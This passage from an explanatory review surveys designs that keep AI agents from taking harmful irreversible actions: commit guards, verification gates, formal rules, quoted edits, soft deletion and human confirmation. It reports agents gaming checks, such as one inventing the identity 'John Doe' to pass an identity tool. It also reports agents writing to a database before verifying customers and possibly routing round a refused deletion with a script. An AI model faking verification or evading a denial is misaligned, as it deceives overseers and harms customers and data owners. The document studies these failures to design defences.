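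He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, combine all these tests in a single step that covers data, supporting evidence, policy and authority. Their prototype stopped every error they introduced and added 3.22 milliseconds on average, which is slower than testing one record but far faster than a model generating its next sentence.

### What the agent does after a block

After a guard blocks an action, the agent still has to decide what to do next. Zheng and colleagues examined this with 1,839 blocked actions for which no retry was safe. They varied what the agent learned about the block and counted how often it retried the same action.

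| Information after the block | Agent tried again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a reading from a copy that may lag behind | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| Which precondition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

Current information explains part of the improvement, and a clear reason explains most of the rest. Naming the exact precondition reduced retries by only 3.6 percentage points, less than the five-point minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful difference. The guard remained in place throughout, so a retry would have wasted time but done no damage.

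An agent that waits a long time before acting may also need to respond to changes before it reaches the guard. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans to refund £80 under a limit of £100 and then waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90, the refund is still valid, so the agent can keep its plan. If the customer's display name changes, the software only has to update the name. If the product turns out not to be defective, the agent should reconsider the case. If the limit falls to £50 or a colleague has already paid the refund, the software should block the payment.

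Lyu and colleagues' system records the conditions behind each planned action and, when something changes, tests only the conditions that the change could affect. Across 84,000 safe changes, it never made the agent replan, while a rule that required replanning after any new version did so every time. Neither allowed an unsafe payment. The runs repeat only 15 distinct cases and use no language model, so they show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules would suit a real business. Lyu and colleagues also stress that this early test leaves a gap before the payment, which only the system that makes the payment can close.

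ShiftGuard's retry figures come from four open models with about three to eight billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading systems. Stronger models may well copy version numbers correctly and retry less often. The guards' other results should depend less on the model, since the database tests the same conditions whichever model proposes the write, and two models of about 30 billion parameters gave similar results. But the traffic was synthetic, the database ran on a single machine, and the researchers fixed the share of harmless changes. A company that wants to know how often a version guard would block writes needlessly has to record which changes occur between its own agents' checks and actions.

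### Physical actions

A robot has no equivalent of a conditional write. Its camera takes an image, its software processes it, and the saw reaches the wood some time later. No physical process tests for a hand and makes the cut in one indivisible step. A closed door around the saw can act as a lock by keeping hands out until the cut is finished, but it doesn't help with a hazard already inside, such as a nail in the wood.

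Where the robot can't keep the hazard out, it should go on checking as the saw approaches and be able to stop until the last possible moment. How late that moment can be depends on the robot's speed v, its reaction time τ and how hard it can brake, a. To stop before contact, it needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a)

If it sees nothing wrong at that distance and carries on at the same speed, contact follows after

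τ + v/(2a)

At a given speed, the robot's check-use gap is shortest if it makes its final check at the last point where it can still stop the saw before it touches the wood. Suppose the saw approaches at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. That point is then 10 centimetres from the wood, and the gap is 0.2 seconds. If the robot had relied on an image from the start of a two-second movement, the gap would have been ten times as long. Halving the speed moves the last abort point to less than 4 centimetres from the wood and shortens the gap to 0.15 seconds. The gap can't be shorter than the reaction time, however slowly the saw moves.

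An abort point is useful only if stopping there is safe. A robot can halt a saw above the wood without damage, but if it halts while carrying a full open pan, it may spill the contents. The robot must also decide while it can still control the outcome. In Shaik and Venkataraman's hardest simulation, the safety override acted too late.

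## Designs that make the check happen

If the system that applies an action has no commit guard, a designer has to get the check done another way or make a missed check less harmful. A written instruction works only if the agent follows it. A gate depends less on the agent because it blocks the action until a check is recorded. Some actions test a condition as they run, and making an action recoverable limits the damage even when every check has failed.

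### Written instructions

A company can tell the storage agent to list the volumes before every deletion. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin et al., 2026) tests how well such instructions work in a simulated bank, where an agent must verify a customer's identity before it changes the database. The agents received three "skill files", plain-language descriptions of the bank's procedures totalling about 4,600 tokens.

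When the prompt already contained the bank documents each task required, the files reduced the share of tasks in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made at least one change before verifying the customer from 41.7% to 15.6%. However, the share of tasks it completed correctly also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. The files significantly reduced early changes in only three of the ten combinations of model and document search, the three in which agents often made such changes without the files.

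These rates depend partly on which model simulates the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash made early changes in 32.0% of tasks with a weak customer model and in 10.4% with a stronger one.

Instructions are easy to write and can make a careless agent more careful. They don't make the agent safe enough to trust with deletions, because when the stakes are as high as they are with vol-7, skipping even one check in ten is too many.

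### A gate in front of every write

Lim and colleagues also tried two ways of enforcing the same rule in software. The first moved each conversation through fixed phases, such as greeting, verification and execution, and offered the agent only the tools allowed in the current phase. The second let the agent use all its tools in any order, but intercepted any write (a tool call that changes the database) that came before a logged verification and told the agent to verify the customer. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

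| Design | Tasks with an unverified write | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added structure | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Fixed phases | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on each write | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

The phases gave no protection because the code checked which phase the conversation seemed to be in instead of checking the write itself. When the code identified the wrong phase, an early write could go through. The phases also removed tools the agent needed, and they significantly lowered success on four of the five models when the prompt contained the required documents.

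With the gate, all 467 writes came after a logged verification. The design guarantees this, so the more informative finding is that success did not measurably fall. But the test was mild, because the agent without a gate broke the rule in only about four tasks, which left the gate little to block. Lim and colleagues also ran the test only once, on one model. A gate on Haiku would intervene far more often and might lower success more.

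They attribute the higher cost to longer conversations. But if only four tasks needed extra steps, each would have had to cost about 35 times as much as a normal task, so something else probably contributed.

A designer also has to choose carefully which actions the gate covers. Lim and colleagues count transferring a customer to a human as a write. A gate that covers every action they count as a write would stop an agent from asking for help with a customer it can't verify.

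### Whether the recorded check was real

The gate checks for a log entry that the agent makes itself. Under the bank's rules, which come from *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the benchmark on which Lim and colleagues built their tests, the agent looks up the customer's record, compares at least two of four details (date of birth, e-mail, phone number and address) with what the customer has said, and then calls a separate logging tool. An agent that called the logging tool without comparing anything would also open the gate. So "0 of 467" means that no write came before a logged verification, not that the agent had confirmed every customer's identity.

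*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity check that passed without verifying the customer's identity. In a simulated shop, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to share personal details. The agent called the identity tool with an invented name, John Doe, and postcode, 12345. The tool accepted the name, the agent changed the address, and the benchmark scored the task as a success. The model behind this agent used made-up identifiers in 93.7% of its runs in the shop.

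The opposite error is also possible. *Veritas* (2026) describes a banking task in which the customer supplies her details in the conversation. When the researchers removed the logging call but left the conversation unchanged, the benchmark's official verifier rejected the run because the database contained no record of a verification.

The software should instead write the record from the result of the check. A customer's answers could go to a tool that compares them with the database and logs the outcome, so that the agent can't log a pass by itself. For vol-7, the record should come from the storage service's own reply and include the volume's identifier, its state and the time. The gate for vol-7 needs the identifier to reject a listing of vol-6, and the time to reject the 14:00 listing at midnight.

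Sah and colleagues propose a related rule: software should reject any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session. This would have prevented the error in the John Doe case, but it wouldn't stop an agent from using a real customer's identifier for the wrong person.

Even a genuine check covers only the fact it tests. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) used the same simulated bank with dishonest callers, and the four agents tested resisted the fraud in 49% to 65% of 107 tasks. In one kind of case, a verified customer admits that the money in their account is somebody else's payroll, then asks to move it to another of their own accounts, which is normally allowed. An identity gate would let the transfer through. To stop it, the designer would have to anticipate the case and add another condition.

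### "Check before acting" as a formal rule

Some designers write such conditions in a formal language. For the storage agent, "check before deleting" could read as follows, where aᵢ is the agent's action at step i and oⱼ is the observation returned at step j:

if aᵢ = delete(v), then for some earlier step j, aⱼ = list(v) and oⱼ = "free"

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforces rules of this form:

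1. The software keeps a trace, a record of every tool call, its result and relevant facts about the system's state.
2. When the model proposes a call, the software adds it to a copy of the trace.
3. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, tests whether the longer trace would still obey the rules.
4. If it wouldn't, the software makes the model generate a different call and penalises the one it has just rejected. The call runs only once it passes.

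Agent-C can reject a call while an open model is still writing it, but has to wait for a closed model to finish the call.

In simulated customer service tasks without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 did so 83.7% of the time. With Agent-C, both models followed the rules 100% of the time. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Some of this increase may come from the measure, which doesn't count tasks that the agent completed by breaking a rule.

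The 100% refers to the rules as somebody wrote them. The rule for vol-7 above has an obvious hole, since the 14:00 listing satisfies it forever. One repair is to add a time limit, such as

tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ 6 seconds,

which is the age at which a re-check started to be worthwhile in the earlier calculation. Another is to test the current state directly. Agent-C can do this, for instance by looking up whether an order belongs to the customer who has logged in. The test still comes before the call runs, so a short check-use gap remains.

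Translating a plain-language policy into formal rules can also leave gaps. The simulated shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The formal condition in Kamath and colleagues' paper accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so on its own it doesn't test whether the card belongs to the customer. They report that the leading language models can translate plain-language policies into Agent-C's rules. Dantas and colleagues, reviewing work on a different formal language, cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations had the right meaning. A company should therefore test each rule on cases with known answers, including some that the rule should block.

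### Testing a command before it runs

A gate can also run a check itself instead of requiring the agent to do it. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Althoubi built a verifier for shell commands, the typed instructions coding agents use to operate a computer. The verifier checks whether the command has valid syntax, whether the program it names exists on the machine, and whether each option appears in the program's help text.

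The test set contains 9,930 commands for 482 programs. One-fifth are valid examples written by people. Althoubi made the rest by introducing one of four errors into valid commands: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, a made-up long option, or a made-up short option. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones, usually in less than 3 milliseconds.

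The first two tests caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one. Every false alarm came from the third test, because some programs accept options that the verifier failed to find in their help text. When the verifier gave no verdict on the most ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it still caught 95.8% of invalid commands.

Four-fifths of these commands were invalid, a far higher share than a working agent is likely to produce. If only one command in 100 were invalid, then out of 10,000 commands the original verifier would catch about 96 of the 100 invalid ones but also reject 990 valid ones, so fewer than one rejection in eleven would be correct. Althoubi sensibly suggests blocking commands that fail the first two tests and only warning the agent about doubtful options.

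The verifier wouldn't stop the deletion of vol-7, because the command to delete it is valid, and so is `rm -rf` with the wrong folder. An invalid command often fails with an error anyway, so this kind of check mainly prevents wasted time and the occasional command that does something unintended.

### Edits that carry their own condition

Althoubi's second experiment is much closer to the vol-7 problem. Somebody changes a file after a coding agent has read it, and the effect of the agent's edit then depends on how it identifies the place to change.

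Suppose that lines 39 and 40 of a file are

`timeout = 30`
`retries = 3`

and the agent wants five retries. It can send "replace line 40 with `retries = 5`". If a colleague has just added a line at the top of the file, line 40 is now the timeout setting. The edit overwrites it without any error. The program has lost its timeout, and because the old `retries = 3` is still there on the next line, it goes on making three retries.

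The agent can instead send "find `retries = 3` and replace it with `retries = 5`". This works even if the line has moved. If the colleague has already changed the line to `retries = 4`, the tool finds no match and reports an error, and the agent can read the file again. The search text is a precondition that the editing tool tests as part of the edit.

To measure the difference, Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 real Python files and recorded the correct result of each in advance. He wrote the same edits in several formats and, before applying them, altered the files by adding or removing lines above the target or changing the indentation. A silent error is an edit that was applied incorrectly without raising an error.

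| How the edit finds its place | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file altered | Silent error, file altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Standard diff, with surrounding lines | 100% | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |

Line numbers worked perfectly until the file changed, but then a shift of one line corrupted 99.1% of the files. Exact quotation often failed too, but without corrupting the file, and the agent had to read the file again and retry. These figures don't measure how often a file changes while an agent is working on it.

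Even in unchanged files, edits that identified a function by its name changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases, because some files contain two functions with the same name. Quoted text can also appear more than once in a file. When the tool used the first match instead of refusing such text, silent errors with exact quotation rose from 0% to 2.0%. Approximate matching produced silent errors in 39.3% of cases when one edit changed two or more places, each with a shorter quotation. An editing tool that required a long enough quotation and refused ambiguous matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

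Like any precondition guard, a quotation has limited coverage: it detects changes only in the quoted text. If the colleague has changed how another part of the program uses the number of retries, the quoted text still matches and the edit goes through.

The same choice exists outside programming. A command to delete "the third volume in the list" has the same weakness as an edit by line number, because if a new volume pushes vol-7 from third to fourth place, the command will delete the wrong volume. Using the volume's permanent identifier prevents this.

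### Making a mistake recoverable

Checks will sometimes fail, so it also makes sense to limit what a failure can destroy. The table applies four common ways of doing this, plus human confirmation, to vol-7. The costs are based on its storage price of $10 a month.

| Design | Which missing check it covers | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run: list what a command would affect without running it | One never made, such as a look at the exact target | The targets change before the real run | A second or two |
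| Delayed execution: schedule the deletion and tell the owner | One never made, if the owner knows the missing fact | The owner doesn't read the notice | About 33 cents a day |
| Soft deletion: take the volume offline but keep the data | Any, if somebody notices the loss in time | Nobody notices in time | About $2.33 a week |
| Narrow permissions: let the agent reach only some volumes | Any, for volumes out of its reach | Mistakes with the volumes it can reach | Staff time to grant access |
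| Human confirmation | One never made, if the person knows the missing fact | The person relies on outdated facts | Staff time for each request |

A dry run catches mistakes such as typing vol-17 for vol-7, if someone or something compares its list of targets with what the agent intended. Git's clean command, for example, has an option to list the files it would delete without deleting them. But a dry run, like any other observation, goes out of date. If the real command works out its targets again, it may delete something that wasn't on the list. It is safer to save the list and restrict the real run to the items on it.

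Delaying a deletion can make the original problem worse. Scheduling it a day ahead gives the finance department time to object, but the listing will be a day old when the deletion runs. At the hazard rate used earlier, a volume that is free at 14:10 today will almost certainly be in use at 14:10 tomorrow, so the service has to check again just before deleting it.

Soft deletion works only if people notice that something is missing before the recovery period ends. The service therefore has to cut off access to the volume at once, while keeping the data. A database server that loses its disk will raise errors within seconds, and an engineer can restore the volume. The finance department may not open last year's accounts for months, so a one-week recovery period would rarely help them.

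Narrow permissions are the only one of these designs that works without anyone having to know or notice anything. But they also prevent an agent from doing unusual jobs, and staff who tire of granting exceptions may hand out a broader token, like the one in the PocketOS incident.

### Asking a person to confirm

A person may know something the agent can't look up, and may have authority the agent lacks. But each request takes attention, and people who get too many stop reading them.

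*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 105 of them, inadequate user review of the agent's actions contributed to the damage. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise produce. In 31, the user approved the action, but the prompt gave too little information to judge it. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Because all the reports involve damage, they don't show how often approval prevents harm.

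*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver as easily as growing trust.

Careful review is hard to keep up. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, each takes 30 seconds to review properly, and one in 500 would do harm. The reviewer spends 100 minutes a day and finds something to refuse about every two and a half days. A reviewer who approves everything saves most of that time and usually sees no bad result. A reinforcement learning agent learns to skip its checks from the same misleading experience.

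Asking less often is probably the best remedy. If only five of the 200 actions would be hard to undo, and the software asks only about those, careful review takes two and a half minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings where recovery would be difficult. The software needs a reliable way to tell which actions are hard to undo, and the disagreements over tool labels described earlier show that this problem is unsolved.

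The prompt should also show the volume's current state instead of the 14:00 listing, so the software should check the volume when the reviewer opens the request.

A refusal also has to prevent the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* discusses what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. An agent whose delete request is refused may still be able to run a script that does the same thing, unless its permissions also block the script.

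### Learned judgement or fixed gates

Fixed gates block only what someone wrote a rule for, and they can't distinguish a harmless exception from a dangerous one. A model that judges each action in context could in principle catch dangers that no rule covers and allow harmless exceptions. It could detect that a customer has just admitted the money isn't theirs, or that a volume named "accounts-final" probably matters to someone.

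The strongest evidence for this view comes from systems that keep learning while in use. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through 1,024 simulated tasks, many of which included attacks. After each task, their system used feedback on the result to revise its written safety rules, memory and permissions. After the first 512 tasks, they also retrained the guard, a separate model that judged whether actions were safe, penalizing it more for passing an unsafe action than for blocking a safe one.

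| Protection | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Guard model that doesn't change | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| Best earlier system that adapts | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo | 14.0% | 76.1% |

SafeCoEvo was safer than the unchanging guard and completed more tasks, so it didn't gain safety just by blocking more. But the unchanging guard is also a learned model, so the experiment shows only that a guard does better if it can adapt. It doesn't show that learned judgement does better than a hard rule like "no write before a verification".

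Those who favour gates reply that 14% is still one task in seven, and that a guard with that record would be unacceptable for permanent deletions. SafeCoEvo also learns from official feedback after every task, whereas a company may not discover for months that a deletion did harm.

Blocking an action also doesn't complete the task. In the study with the invented John Doe, a language model reviewed each proposed action. For one of the two agents, it stopped 94.1% of the rule-breaking proposals in the shop, yet that agent completed fewer than 1% of the tasks both correctly and within the rules. The reviewer evidently missed the made-up identifiers, and after a block the agent rarely found an acceptable alternative. Both agents were small open models that completed few tasks even without a reviewer, and Dantas and colleagues note that nobody has replicated the finding. Lim and colleagues' gate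 did better, perhaps because its response to a blocked write included exact instructions for the next step, and the model receiving them was stronger.

A company can combine a learned guard with a fixed gate by putting the guard first and letting it block actions but never override the gate. If the gate misses 20% of hazards because nobody listed them, and the guard catches half of those, 10% of all hazards still get through. The drawback is that the company has to deal with false alarms from both.

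### Deleting vol-7 with the designs combined

Suppose the company rebuilds its clean-up around these ideas. The agent's access token lets it list volumes and request a soft deletion, but not permanently erase anything.

1. At 14:00 the agent lists the volumes and finds vol-7 free.
2. At 14:10 it asks to delete vol-7, giving both the name and the permanent identifier. The service rejects the request if the two don't match.
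3. The gate looks up vol-7's owner in the company's records. If the owner is a department other than the one that ordered the clean-up, or the records name nobody, a person has to approve the request on a screen that shows the volume's current state.
4. The storage service tests whether vol-7 is free and takes it offline, in a single atomic step.
5. The service keeps the data for seven days and tells the owner. If nobody restores the volume in that time, the service erases it.

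If the database server attached vol-7 at 14:06, the service refuses in step 4 and names the server in its reply, so the agent can move on. If the volume holds the finance department's accounts, the gate sends the request to somebody in that department, who declines it. If the agent types vol-17 by mistake, the identifier doesn't match. If a server tries to attach vol-7 at 14:11, it gets an error, and an engineer can bring the volume back.

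None of this requires the agent to remember to re-check. The instruction to list the volumes first is still worth keeping, because it avoids requests the service would refuse.

The agent can still copy both the name and the identifier from the wrong line of the listing. They then match, and the company has to rely on the later steps. The ownership records may also be wrong. If people notice 90% of harmful deletions within the week, restoring a volume costs $20, and each of the others still costs $1,000, a harmful deletion costs $118 on average. Keeping the data for a week reduces the saving from $10 to about $7.67. With a perfect listing at the earlier price of $1, deleting vol-7 is worthwhile as long as the chance of a hazard that the listing can't detect is below about 5%, compared with about 0.9% without soft deletion.

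A longer recovery period would catch more mistakes, but 30 days of storage would use up the whole $10. If people need the data only once a year, the company would do better to copy it to cheaper storage before deleting the volume.
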